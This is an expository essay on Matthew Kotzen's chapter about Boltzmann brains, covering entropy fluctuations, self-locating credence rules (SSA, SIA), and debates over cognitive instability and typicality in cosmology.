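# Matthew Kotzen on what follows from the possibility of Boltzmann brains

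## Boltzmann brains, counting observers, and the question Kotzen takes up

A Boltzmann brain is a hypothetical conscious observer formed by a random fluctuation of matter, whose apparent memories have no connection with any real past. Some respectable theories of the universe predict far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers, who arose by normal physical and biological processes after a highly ordered beginning. Some of these brains would briefly have exactly the experiences you are having now. If such a theory is true, what reason do you have to think you are an ordinary observer? And if you have no good reason, does that count against the theory?

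The philosopher Matthew Kotzen took up these questions in a 2021 chapter, "What Follows from the Possibility of Boltzmann Brains?". Its companion piece is by the physicist Sean Carroll, who had already set out his side in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), arguing that cosmologists should reject any theory on which such brains predominate. The dispute rests on some physics and some contested rules of probability.

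### Order by accident

The molecules in a box of gas could be positioned and moving in a vast number of ways that look identical from outside, with the same temperature and pressure. Entropy measures the number of these arrangements, W, by the formula S = k log W, where k is a constant. Gas spread evenly through the box has high entropy and gas gathered in one corner has low entropy, because there are far more ways to be spread evenly. Molecules moving at random nearly always pass from the rare kind of arrangement to the common kind. Ludwig Boltzmann came to understand the second law of thermodynamics this way in the late nineteenth century. Entropy rises because a rise is overwhelmingly probable, though a fall remains possible.

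A gas at maximum entropy is in equilibrium, but it still occasionally drifts into a slightly more orderly state and back. The probability of an entropy drop of size ΔS is proportional to e^(-ΔS), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. This factor is about 1 in 22,000 for a drop of 10 units and about 1 in 485 million for a drop of 20. So a fluctuation with some particular feature will almost certainly be the smallest fluctuation that has it.

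Boltzmann tried to use this to answer his critic Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo had cited a theorem of Henri Poincaré's, which says that a closed mechanical system eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state, so its entropy cannot rise forever. Boltzmann gave several replies, which Carroll notes were not all consistent with each other. One was that the universe started in a very improbable state, an ancestor of what philosophers now call the Past Hypothesis. Another, which he credited to his assistant Dr. Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is ancient and in equilibrium, and that we live in a galaxy-sized patch that has fluctuated out of equilibrium. On this view, we find ourselves in such a patch because nobody could live in the regions that are in equilibrium.

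The problem, which Arthur Eddington noticed in 1931, is that a galaxy contains far more order than observers need. If the only condition is that the universe contains mathematical physicists, we should expect the most disorganised universe that still has some. Richard Feynman made the same point to Caltech undergraduates using a box of black and white molecules, in a passage that Carroll reproduces in a blog post, *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains*. Suppose you look at one small piece of the box and find the colours separated. If that happened by accident, you should expect the rest of the box to be mixed. But when astronomers look at new parts of the sky, they find more order, so Feynman concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation.

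In *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004), Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo drew the extreme conclusion that, on Boltzmann's picture, the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is just your brain, complete with "memories" of telescope images, forming out of chaos and dissolving again.

Two objections come up often. George Musser, a reader of Carroll's post, wondered whether a brain that pictures an orderly cosmos must contain as much order as the cosmos. Carroll replied that the relevant quantity is entropy, not complexity, and that making a brain with such a picture in it takes a much smaller drop in entropy than making the cosmos it pictures. The other objection is that evolution is a likelier source of brains than chance. This is true on Earth, because the biosphere is very far from equilibrium, a condition it owes to the low entropy of the early universe. But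 starting from equilibrium, a biosphere would first have to form by chance, which is vastly less probable than a single brain forming that way.

The same reasoning explains why a Boltzmann brain's memories are worthless as evidence of its past. A photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence that the party happened. But the laws of physics determine what happens next from the present state alone, so a photograph or a memory of a party can form by chance without the party ever having happened.

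### Why the standard cosmology may have the problem

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about Boltzmann brains. The universe would either collapse much too soon for even one brain to form by chance, or expand until nothing was left to make brains from. Then in 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a dark energy whose density never changes, which is equivalent to Einstein's cosmological constant, Λ. The standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, is named after this constant and cold dark matter.

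If Λ really is constant, the universe expands for ever and approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and steadily accelerating. Each region of de Sitter space has a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach it. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that this horizon gives off heat, much as a black hole does. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, gives the temperature as about 2 × 10^-30 of a degree above absolute zero. Because the heat lasts for ever, de Sitter space is very like Boltzmann's eternal warm box. Rare collisions between energetic particles of radiation would produce matter, and far more rarely the matter would happen to form a brain. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, says that ordinary observers can exist only during a finite period of cosmic history, while Boltzmann brains can exist during a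 far longer one.

None of this is settled physics. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, point out that the evidence about dark energy is inconclusive and changing fast, and Carroll himself doubts that de Sitter space fluctuates in the way needed to produce Boltzmann brains.

If it does, though, the numbers are extremely lopsided. Carroll works them out for two toy universes, each about the size of our observable universe. Universe A lasts around 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours. Universe B lasts around e^(10^122) seconds, the expected time for a system with the entropy of our future de Sitter space to return close to its starting state.

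Ordinary observers are equally numerous in both, since they all live in the aftermath of the Big Bang. Carroll's lower bound on their number is 10^11, about the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. His upper bound is 10^124, which allows 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars, enough to include many simulated people.

For the brains he needs a rate of formation. Say that a working brain contains at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons. Each has a mass equivalent to about 10^9 electronvolts of energy, whereas a typical particle in the surrounding heat bath carries only about 10^-33. Making the brain therefore uses up some 10^66 particles of the bath. The entropy of such a bath is roughly the number of particles in it, so ΔS is about 10^66, and the rate of formation is about e^(-10^66). (Per second, or per year? It makes no difference to a number this small.)

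In universe A there is far too little time, so the expected number of Boltzmann brains is practically zero. In universe B the expected number is e^(-10^66) × e^(10^122), or e^(10^122 - 10^66). Since 10^66 is negligible next to 10^122, B contains about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains. The conclusion would be the same if the brain were a million times heavier or ordinary observers were a trillion times more common. It depends almost entirely on whether brains fluctuate into existence at all and how much time there is for this to happen.

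### From counting observers to judging theories

Explaining how these observer counts can support or undermine a theory requires some terms from probability. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence given that the hypothesis is true, a usage that Dogramaci and Schoenfield call "confusing but entrenched". Bayes's theorem connects credences to likelihoods: your new odds between two hypotheses are your old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

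Here the evidence is your own experience, but you could know everything about what the universe contains and still not know which of its inhabitants you are. A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about who, where or when you are, rather than about what the universe is like. In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed two rules for reasoning about such matters. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a certain set, called your reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal.

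The standard argument against Boltzmann brains relies on SSA. In universe B nearly every observer is a Boltzmann brain, so if I lived there I would almost certainly be one. I am not one, so I don't live there. In Carroll's formal version, the likelihood of each theory is roughly the fraction of observers who are ordinary under that theory, about 1 for A and about e^(-10^122) for B. Hardly any prior preference for B could outweigh that difference.

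Smaller numbers make the machinery easier to see. Let cosmology S contain 10 ordinary observers. Let cosmology L contain the same 10, plus 990 Boltzmann brains whose experiences are a disordered jumble. You start with equal credence in each, and your experience is orderly. Taking all observers as the reference class, SSA gives your evidence a likelihood of 1 in S, where everyone's experience is orderly, and of 10/1000 in L. The calculation is

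credence in L = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. You began undecided, and you are now 99% sure of S because your experience isn't a mess.

The result depends heavily on the reference class. If you count only observers with orderly experiences, both cosmologies have 10 members in the class, the evidence has a likelihood of 1 in each, and L stays at 50%. SIA also gives 50% if you count all observers. L has 1,000 observers to S's 10, so SIA multiplies L's prior odds by 100, and the likelihoods then divide them by 100. The 990 brains therefore give someone who accepts SIA no argument against L.

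Many philosophers think SIA favors theories with many observers too strongly, and the standard complaint is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. If the extra 990 observers in L were ordinary people with orderly experiences, nothing you have seen would distinguish the two cosmologies. SSA would leave you at 50%, but SIA would make you 99% confident in L. With realistic numbers that confidence would approach certainty, and a philosopher could tell physicists that they didn't need to run the experiment, which does look presumptuous. But SSA with its widest reference class has a similar problem, since in the original case it lowered your confidence in L from 50% to 1% without any astronomical observations. Carroll concedes that the innocent-sounding assumption that we are typical "grants us enormous leverage" over which theory to believe, and the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki base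 an objection to the whole argument on this.

The premise "I am not one" is also weak. It was easy to accept in the small case, because the 990 brains had disordered experiences and yours are orderly. But a universe as long-lived as B would also produce, by chance, observers with arms and legs in apparently normal rooms, and observers who seem to remember having just checked the sky and found it normal. These would still outnumber the ordinary observers with the same experiences. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, accounts for this by saying that the brains "dominate" only if they make up the vast majority of the observers you might be, given your evidence. They dominate cosmology B in that sense, but not L. An online essay, *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, states the premise as the claim that my experiences are not spurious, or at least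 that I have to assume they aren't if I am to do any science.

An assumption we have to make is much weaker than evidence, so Carroll calls the standard argument "not quite correct". He argues for the same conclusion on different grounds. He says these cosmologies are cognitively unstable, meaning that believing one takes away your reasons for believing it.

### Kotzen's three aims

Carroll and Kotzen face each other in the opening part of a Routledge collection edited by Dasgupta, Dotan and Weslake (2021), *Current Controversies in Philosophy of Science*, which sets twelve authors to debate six questions. Theirs is "Are Boltzmann Brains Bad?". (Some papers date Kotzen's chapter to 2020, among them Elga's earlier draft, *Bracketing and Boltzmann brains* (2024). The library record for Dasgupta and colleagues shows a digital edition already online that November.)

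Kotzen says in his abstract that he does not hope to resolve the large questions, and he sets himself three tasks. First, he argues against Carroll and the philosopher David Albert, who hold that the hypothesis that he is a Boltzmann brain can be ruled out because it is cognitively unstable, meaning that it undermines itself. Kotzen considers this instability interesting and important but not enough by itself to rule the hypothesis out. Second, he argues against Hartle and Srednicki that nobody can coherently believe both that most observers in the universe are Boltzmann brains and that they are probably not one themselves. Finally, he briefly surveys the problems that Boltzmann brains pose for several categories of cosmological hypothesis.

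Only part of Kotzen's reasoning is documented. Avni (2022), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, quotes in full a paragraph of his about the low-entropy past, and Maggiani paraphrases two of his points about instability. The abstract gives only his conclusion about Hartle and Srednicki and only the topic of the survey of cosmologies. The reasoning given below for these two parts is reconstructed, and each reconstruction is labeled.

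## Whether a self-undermining hypothesis can be ruled out for that reason

The argument from cognitive instability has four steps. Carroll built it on what Albert had written about similar puzzles in statistical mechanics.

1. The astronomical evidence supports a cosmology in which Boltzmann brains dominate.
2. If that cosmology is true, I am probably a Boltzmann brain.
3. If I am a Boltzmann brain, my apparent memories of the astronomical evidence got into my head by chance.
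4. So if I accept the cosmology, I have to conclude that I have no reason to accept it.

You can infer "I am probably a Boltzmann brain" from the cosmology only if you accept indifference among duplicates, the rule that you should give equal credence to being each of the observers who share your evidence. Some philosophers reject that rule, but I will assume it for now.

It is unreasonable to be confident of something because of certain evidence while also being confident that the evidence is random, though this involves no contradiction. Elga compares it to being sure that it is 8:17 because a clock reads 8:17, after learning that the clock is broken and displays times at random. It might still be 8:17, but being sure of it on that basis is plainly unreasonable.

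Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, reports a broader version from the philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold and thinks it may be all the answer anyone needs. If my memories are fabrications, so are my memories of every experiment in thermal physics, and those experiments were my only reason for thinking that brains can form by chance. Even my sense that the reasoning is sound might be an accident. So if I believe I am a Boltzmann brain, I lose the scientific support for that hypothesis. It remains possible, but I have no reason to believe it, as with Descartes's deceiving demon, which never had any scientific support.

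### From "nobody can believe it" to "it is improbable"

Carroll goes further and proposes giving any cognitively unstable cosmology a prior credence of zero, or very close to it. A theory that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever astronomers observe. He relies on the prior because he thinks evidence can't rule such a theory out, since any observation that seemed to count against it could itself be a fluctuation. He rejects the whole cosmology, not just the hypothesis that he is one of its Boltzmann brains. He says that keeping the cosmology while claiming to be an ordinary observer would rely on a fact about your location that you cannot access.

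The instability argument shows only that nobody can justifiably believe a hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is improbable or false. Carroll summarizes it by saying that such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed", and he concedes that we may really be living in a fluctuation with completely false memories. So he doesn't claim that the theories are false. He adds the claim that they are improbable, "if only on pragmatic grounds".

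Kotzen denies that instability is enough to justify the addition. According to Maggiani, he holds that instability and a low prior are distinct properties of a hypothesis, even if they sometimes go together. The counterexample is a conspiracy theory in which some group manipulates all my evidence, including my evidence about the manipulation. I could never have evidence-based reasons to believe this theory. But if it is reasonable on independent grounds and would explain what I see, it may deserve more than a very low credence.

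The broken clock example suggests that Kotzen is right. When you learn that the clock is broken, you should go back to what you thought before you looked at it. If you left home at eight for a walk that usually takes fifteen minutes, and you have just arrived, you should still think 8:17 quite likely. Someone who gave Boltzmann-brain-dominated cosmologies a credence of 20% before hearing any astronomy, and then decided that the astronomy was worthless, should go back to 20%, and the instability of those cosmologies gives them no reason to go to zero instead.

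Carroll's reason for the low prior is that it seems unreasonable to give substantial credence to the prospect that we have no right to give substantial credence to anything. This is somewhat persuasive, but people often do something like this on a small scale. For example, a patient waking from an anaesthetic can sensibly think it quite likely that her judgement is currently unreliable.

Elga's draft, *Bracketing and Boltzmann brains*, raises a stranger difficulty. Simulated people could also be massively deceived, and we might control whether they ever exist. Suppose we build sensors that will trigger the creation of vast numbers of deceived simulated people if, and only if, a nuclear war starts. If a world full of deceived observers has a prior near zero, we should be almost certain that the sensors will never go off. Then either something mysteriously prevents every attempt to build the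 equipment, or we have a way to prevent nuclear war and anything else a sensor can detect. Carroll could avoid this by ruling out every theory on which such deception *might* arise, but that would also reject many theories on which it never does. Elga calls the worry "far from decisive", but it does show how odd it is to set a credence about the world by asking whether we could accept the answer.

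### Avni's three premises

Avni accepts that there is a puzzle but thinks Carroll rejects the wrong part of it. He makes three claims about what someone should think if they seem to remember strong scientific evidence that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

- *Science*: supposing that you are an ordinary observer, you should be nearly certain that Boltzmann brains are in the majority.
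- *Typicality*: supposing that Boltzmann brains are in the majority, you should be nearly certain that you are one. Supposing that ordinary observers are, you should be nearly certain that you are one of those.
- *Unreliable*: supposing that you are a Boltzmann brain, you need not be nearly certain that Boltzmann brains are in the majority.

The three claims can't all be true, though each sounds right. To see why, suppose "nearly certain" means odds of 100 to 1, and give 100 units of credence to being an ordinary observer in a universe where most observers are ordinary. Science and Typicality then determine how much credence each other possibility gets.

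| | Boltzmann brains in the majority | Ordinary observers in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| You are a Boltzmann brain | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| You are an ordinary observer | 10,000 | 100 |

Science makes the bottom left entry 100 times the bottom right. Typicality makes the top left 100 times the bottom left, and the top right a hundredth of the bottom right. The top left is therefore a million times the top right. This means that, supposing you are a Boltzmann brain, the odds that Boltzmann brains are in the majority are a million to one, but under Unreliable nobody has to accept those odds.

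Carroll's zero prior amounts to rejecting Science, which Avni thinks would radically revise scientific method. By existing standards, evidence can strongly confirm that Boltzmann brains are in the majority, but Carroll would have to treat this one hypothesis as immune to evidence. Making the prior very close to zero doesn't help. If some evidence could overcome it, we can imagine someone who seems to remember having that evidence, and the puzzle returns. If no evidence could, the hypothesis is still immune. The proposal also causes trouble for related hypotheses. We can stably believe that the universe will expand for ever, and confirming this would normally support the existence of Boltzmann brains. It is hard to see how astronomers could go on confirming such hypotheses while the credence in Boltzmann brains never moved.

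Avni's solution is to reject Unreliable. The usual argument for Unreliable is that memories of scientific evidence have evidential value only if you are an ordinary observer, because a Boltzmann brain's memories are random. Avni replies that having the memories and being an ordinary observer may be enough to require confidence, but nobody has shown that both are necessary. His positive argument is that Science and Typicality are true and together imply that Unreliable is false.

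Avni's solution has a serious drawback. In the table, 99% of the total credence is in the top row, so anyone who seems to remember sufficiently strong evidence should be confident of being a Boltzmann brain. Avni accepts this, though he leaves open whether our present evidence is that strong. His solution also depends on Science, which looks less secure once you consider how likely you were to have such memories.

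### A drug that scrambles labels

Elga argues that the instability is an illusion, and he starts with a simpler case. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly certain contains only aspirin. Then you read on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles.

Elga shows that each version of this case has a stable answer, and that the right answer depends on what you believed beforehand. The case still looks as unstable as the Boltzmann brain case. If you haven't taken Labelscramble, you can trust your eyes, so you should conclude from the label that you have. But if you have taken it, you can't trust your eyes, and they were your only reason for thinking you had taken it.

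In Kotzen's first version, you start out certain that the bottle's label is accurate, that Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around, and that your eyesight is otherwise perfect. You can then be certain that you took Labelscramble, because if you had taken aspirin you would have seen an aspirin label. Your reason is that you could not have had this experience without taking Labelscramble, and that reason doesn't depend on your being able to read labels.

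Now suppose that you had considered 100 "fishy" explanations, including Labelscramble, a mislabelled bottle, some other hallucinogen and failing eyes, and had given each a prior of 1 in 10,000. Under each of them, the chance of seeing this label is 1 in 1,000, against 1 in a billion if nothing is wrong. After reading the label, you should be about 99.99% sure that something fishy is going on, but only about 1% sure that it is Labelscramble. So you have good reason to distrust what you see, even though you don't have good reason to accept any particular explanation.

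In the last version, the drug produces random strings of 100 characters, while a mislabelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 such strings, nearly all of them gibberish. If there are 20,000 drugs, you are roughly 10^139 times more likely to see any given drug label if the bottle is mislabelled than if you took Labelscramble. So a label that reads "Labelscramble" is almost conclusive evidence that you didn't take Labelscramble.

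The case with many fishy explanations also counts against another use of instability. In a 2020 paper, Dogramaci argued that because belief in being a Boltzmann brain would rest entirely on ordinary science, it could not undermine that science, and so we may go on trusting the science, including its prediction of Boltzmann brains. Elga agrees in his draft that it would be unreasonable to become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. But it doesn't follow that you can go on trusting the science, because you might instead have to conclude that something is wrong and that you don't know what.

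### What a random brain would experience

Boltzmann brains add a complication, because you may have to distrust your memory as well as your eyes. Elga's draft illustrates this with a story, adapted from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, about two routes to Shangri-La. Everyone who arrives by route A has their memory of it replaced with a false memory of route B. A traveller tosses a fair coin to choose her route, takes route B, and is certain of this until she arrives. Once inside, she should be only 50% confident that she took route B, since she would have the same memory either way. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't produce this drop, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Maggiani explains that Elga's remedy is to "bracket" the memory, which means reasoning from the fact that you *seem* to remember route B rather than from the fact that you took it.

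In the Boltzmann brain case, your evidence is that you seem to remember reading about an accelerating universe. Elga asks what this evidence supports, starting from the credences you had before any evidence. If you completely reject indifference among duplicates, you can be confident that you are a human in a large universe full of Boltzmann brains, and no instability arises. If you accept indifference, you should doubt that you are a human in a large universe, since in such a universe you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain. The main remaining possibilities are that you are a human in a small universe with no Boltzmann brains or a Boltzmann brain in a large one.

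Page, and also Dogramaci and Schoenfield, point out that human experiences have to be reasonably coherent, while a brain that forms by chance could have any jumble of sensations. The range of possible experiences is therefore far wider for the random brain, and any particular orderly experience is far less likely. Norton makes a similar point about what he calls "batty brains". Suppose you remember the sun rising on each of the last 365 days. In a random memory, the sun might or might not rise on each day, which gives 2^365, or about 10^110, possible years. Only one of them has a sunrise every day.

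Suppose for illustration that your evidence consists of just those sunrises and some apparent astronomical evidence for a large universe. A human in a small universe would almost certainly remember the sunrises, but suppose they had only a one in a million chance of having such misleading astronomical evidence. Suppose also, to favour the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, that a Boltzmann brain would be certain to have the astronomical evidence. Its chance of remembering the sunrises would still be only about 1 in 10^110. The evidence then favours your being a human in a small universe by 10^110 / 10^6, or 10^104, to 1. Even if you began a trillion times more confident that you were a Boltzmann brain in a large universe, you would end up favouring the human hypothesis by 10^92 to 1.

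One might object that some Boltzmann brains do have orderly memories, and that in a large enough universe they outnumber the humans who have them. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that your experience may well confirm the narrow hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain with exactly this experience, just as seeing a cup of coffee confirms the hypothesis that you are hallucinating one. But the narrow hypothesis starts with a tiny prior, and the rise in its probability doesn't make it more likely that you are a Boltzmann brain of any kind.

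In Elga's model, the likelihood depends on the *share* of Boltzmann brains with your experience, not on the chance that some brain somewhere has it, which is practically 1 in a universe like Carroll's universe B. Elga says that his model assumes an updating rule in the spirit of SSA, and that it is unclear which rule is correct. Under SIA, 10^110 would be negligible next to the e^(10^122) observers in universe B. Carroll's worry about the leverage that typicality gives us also applies to the model. Dogramaci and Schoenfield avoid some of this by comparing "I am a Boltzmann brain" directly with "I am an ordinary observer", but they have to assume a low credence in being a Boltzmann brain from the start.

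With those assumptions, the model yields much of the result Carroll wanted without a special prior. According to the model, you are most likely a human in a small universe, far less likely a Boltzmann brain in a large universe, and even less likely a human in a large universe. So even if you assume that you are human, you should think that the universe is small and that Avni's Science is false. Page concludes that Boltzmann brain theories are indeed cognitively unstable but that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them.

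Kotzen may have held a similar view. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, lists him among those who treat the order in our experience as strong evidence against being a Boltzmann brain. Elga's draft also cites Kotzen in a footnote, in connection with a rule that evidence counts against a cosmology if very few of its observers share that evidence. If he did hold such a view, his objection to Albert and Carroll is that they dismiss the hypothesis on the wrong grounds.

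Elga also tries to construct the case most favorable to instability. Suppose the astronomical evidence is so overwhelming that a human in a small universe would be even less likely to encounter it than a random brain would be to imagine it. You would then have to consider other fishy hypotheses, such as that everyone you have met is an actor, that you are insane, or that alien scientists are keeping your brain in a vat. You should probably be confident that one of these is true without knowing which. You should think you are a Boltzmann brain only if that hypothesis predicted your evidence vastly better than all the others. Even then the belief would be stable, because your reason for it would be that you were much more likely to have this experience if it were true, just as in the case where only Labelscramble could explain the label.

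### Trusting the reports

In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, Wallace (2022) defends a conclusion like Carroll's without using Page's count of possible experiences. He distinguishes a theory's primary evidence, such as the results of measurements, from our proximal evidence, which is mostly records and testimony about those results. For example, almost everyone who believes in dark energy relies on reports of supernova measurements that other people made. If a self-undermining theory is true, the records probably don't match any real measurements.

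Suppose that, given the records, you are 99% sure they are accurate, but you think there would be only a 1% chance of this if the Boltzmann-brain-dominated cosmology were true. Let c be your credence in the cosmology. Then your credence that the cosmology is true and the records are wrong is 0.99c. This can't exceed 0.01, your total credence that the records are wrong, so c is at most 0.01/0.99, or just over 1%. On these assumptions the records can't make the cosmology probable, however strongly they seem to support it.

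This is a better argument than declaring the prior to be zero, because the low credence follows from things most people already believe. But it assumes that the records are reliable even after you have seen what they contain, and Dogramaci and Schoenfield point out that a sceptic will deny this. They also doubt that the distinction covers every case, such as one where you just look and see a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

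Pittard finds a gap in the defence of Wallace's assumption. Wallace infers that the records are probably reliable because sceptical scenarios have a low prior probability, but such a scenario can still be probable given the evidence if the evidence itself was improbable. For example, the prior probability that you have these records and they are wrong might be one in a billion. If the prior probability that you have them at all is only 1.1 in a billion, then the probability that they are wrong, given that you have them, is about 91%.

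Pittard builds his own sceptical argument from this. He agrees that you shouldn't think you are probably a Boltzmann brain, because your only grounds would be scientific testimony that the belief itself discredits. But he thinks most writers stop there too soon. Suppose you seem to remember an overwhelming scientific consensus for models on which Boltzmann brains outnumber your ordinary duplicates. Given indifference among duplicates, you can't accept that prediction, because you would then have to think you are probably a Boltzmann brain. You could say that the consensus is real but mistaken, but this is harder to believe the stronger the evidence appears to be. The remaining possibility is that there is no such consensus, and a dream, a hoax or a simulation has given you the impression of one.

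He compares it to collecting 100 coins from fountains, shops and the back of the sofa, tossing each once in the woods, and seeing every one land tails. The probability of this by chance is about 1 in 10^30. You might reasonably wonder whether you are dreaming, even if you firmly dismissed that idea in the morning.

The instability argument and the evidence of orderly experience are both objections to the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain. Pittard's sceptic is willing to give up that hypothesis, so neither objection answers the sceptic. Pittard's argument also undercuts Avni's Science in another way, because an ordinary observer who seems to remember strong evidence for Boltzmann brains may have misleading memories. But the argument concerns evidence we don't yet have. Pittard imagines evidence for Boltzmann brains as strong as the evidence for other galaxies, and he concedes that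 the present evidence is far weaker. For now, it would not be especially surprising if the leading cosmological models were wrong about Boltzmann brains.

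## Whether one can believe that most observers are Boltzmann brains and that one is not

If you reject indifference among duplicates, you can accept a cosmology in which most observers are Boltzmann brains and still be confident that you are an ordinary observer. Kotzen argues, against two physicists who disagree, that this combination of beliefs is incoherent.

### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, attack the assumption that we should expect to be typical observers. They imagine two theories, one predicting that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth, and the other predicting no such beings. They say it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans unusual.

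Carroll puts numbers on the example. Suppose that, given what we know of biochemistry, there is a 50% chance of 10^12 Jovians and a 50% chance of none. There were about 6.57 × 10^9 humans when Hartle and Srednicki wrote. If the Jovians exist, then, only about 0.65% of the solar system's intelligent beings are human. Under SSA, with all those beings as the reference class, this fraction is the likelihood of your being human if there are Jovians. Your credence in Jovians therefore falls from 50% to 0.0065 / (1 + 0.0065), or about 0.65%, without any observation of Jupiter.

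Hartle and Srednicki call this the "selection fallacy". The fraction would be the right likelihood if somebody had picked an intelligent being at random from the solar system and got a human, but nobody did. Some beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted each other, and none of this depended on what was happening on Jupiter. If noticing that you are human were a random draw, Hartle and Srednicki would count as two draws and should square the fraction, which is clearly wrong.

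They conclude that when we test a theory, the only other observers who matter are those with exactly our data. How many of them there are doesn't matter, because all we know is that the universe contains our data at least once.

This last claim is too strong, as a version of their own toy model shows. Suppose the universe goes through 10,000 cycles, each either red or blue, and each cycle has a 10% chance of containing an observer. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only 100 are. You see red. The probability that at least one observer sees red is practically 1 on the first theory and 1 - 0.9^100, or about 0.99997, on the second. So your observation hardly favours the all-red theory, even though 99% of observers would see blue if the other theory were true.

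Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) object in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* that this way of reasoning "would put an end to experimental science". If there are enough laboratories in the universe, some will get misleading results by chance. If we reasoned this way, we couldn't reject a theory from our own results until we knew how many other laboratories there were, and building a second laboratory would make the first one's experiments less conclusive.

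Dogramaci and Schoenfield make a similar point with an example from Pittard. An urn holds three marbles, at least one red and at least one blue, and you know that other people have drawn marbles of both colours. You then draw a red one. If you began by thinking a red majority and a blue majority equally likely, you should now be two-thirds confident that most of the marbles are red. You already knew that somebody had drawn a red marble and have now learned that *you* drew one, so evidence about yourself must be relevant.

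### A separate assumption about who we are

Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, bring typicality back as an optional assumption. A physical theory gives probabilities for what the universe contains. If the universe contains several copies of our data, the theory doesn't determine which copy is us, so we must add a probability ξ_A that we are copy A, for each copy. They call this set of probabilities a xerographic distribution. The chance that we will observe some result is then the sum, over all the copies, of ξ_A times the chance that copy A will observe it.

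Setting every ξ_A to 1/N amounts to indifference among duplicates. Srednicki and Hartle treat this as one option among several, and they test each theory together with a distribution. For laboratory experiments they choose the uniform distribution, which avoids the objection about the end of science. For a universe full of Boltzmann brains, they give weight only to copies close enough to a Big Bang that they are much more likely to be ordinary observers than Boltzmann brains. They do this because a Boltzmann brain's future experiences will almost certainly be disordered, so we can't make firm predictions if we assume we are typical.

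The earlier cosmology L had 10 ordinary observers and 990 Boltzmann brains. Suppose that all 1,000 share your evidence, and that the next minute will be normal for the ordinary observers and chaotic for the brains. The uniform distribution gives you a 1% chance of a normal minute, while a distribution that excludes the brains makes it certain. If you start with equal credence in the two distributions and the minute turns out normal, you should then be about 99% confident in the one that excludes the brains. Srednicki and Hartle think successful predictions can support the assumption that we are atypical in this way. They admit that before making some such assumption "we do not know" that we are not Boltzmann brains.

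But once the minute is over, you have only a memory of the test, and most observers with that memory could also be Boltzmann brains. You can trust the memory if you have already adopted the distribution that excludes them, but the memory was supposed to be your evidence for that distribution. Avni suggests that the most charitable reading of such claims is externalist, meaning that what you should believe depends partly on facts you can't discern, such as whether you really did wait.

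Srednicki and Hartle also treat the theory and the distribution as independent when they assign prior credences, which *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) identifies as a crucial assumption. This assumption lets a physicist pair any cosmology with any view about who we are. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, welcomes this freedom because a cosmologist can then give up typicality without giving up the theory that predicts the brains. But it also means that discovering a trillion more brains just like you need not make you less confident that you are ordinary, which is hard to accept.

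### Counting only your duplicates

Taken literally, the combination of beliefs that Kotzen rejects is sometimes fine. In the first version of L, the 990 brains had jumbled experiences, so anyone with orderly experiences could be sure of being among the other 10. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) gives another example. In each of ten possible worlds, ten people each have a different experience, and nine of them are deluded. Nobody has a duplicate in their own world, so indifference among duplicates still allows you to favour the world in which the person with your experience isn't deluded.

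Kotzen's thesis is therefore most plausible when it concerns observers who share your evidence. This report reconstructs the case for it from the work of Carroll, Elga and Builes.

Carroll agrees that we shouldn't reason as if we might have been Jovians. He favours Radford Neal's proposal that you use all your data and then treat yourself as a random member of the group that has exactly that data. This solves the Jupiter problem because no Jovian has your data, so the existence of Jovians doesn't make your data any less likely, and your credence in them stays at 50%. But it doesn't solve the Boltzmann brain problem, because the brains that cause that problem do have your data.

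In L, all 1,000 observers now share your evidence, while the earlier cosmology S has only the 10 ordinary observers. You start with equal credence in L and S.

| | S is true | L is true and you are ordinary | L is true and you are a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA among duplicates | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| SIA | 1% | 1% | 98% |

With SSA, the evidence has a likelihood of 1 in both cosmologies, so L stays at 50%, and indifference assigns 99% of that to your being a brain. With SIA, L gets 100 times as much weight because it has 100 times as many observers, so its probability rises to about 99%. Under either rule, your credence in being a brain is 99% of your credence in L. If you are 95% confident in L, you must be about 94% confident that you are a brain, so you can't also be confident that you are ordinary.

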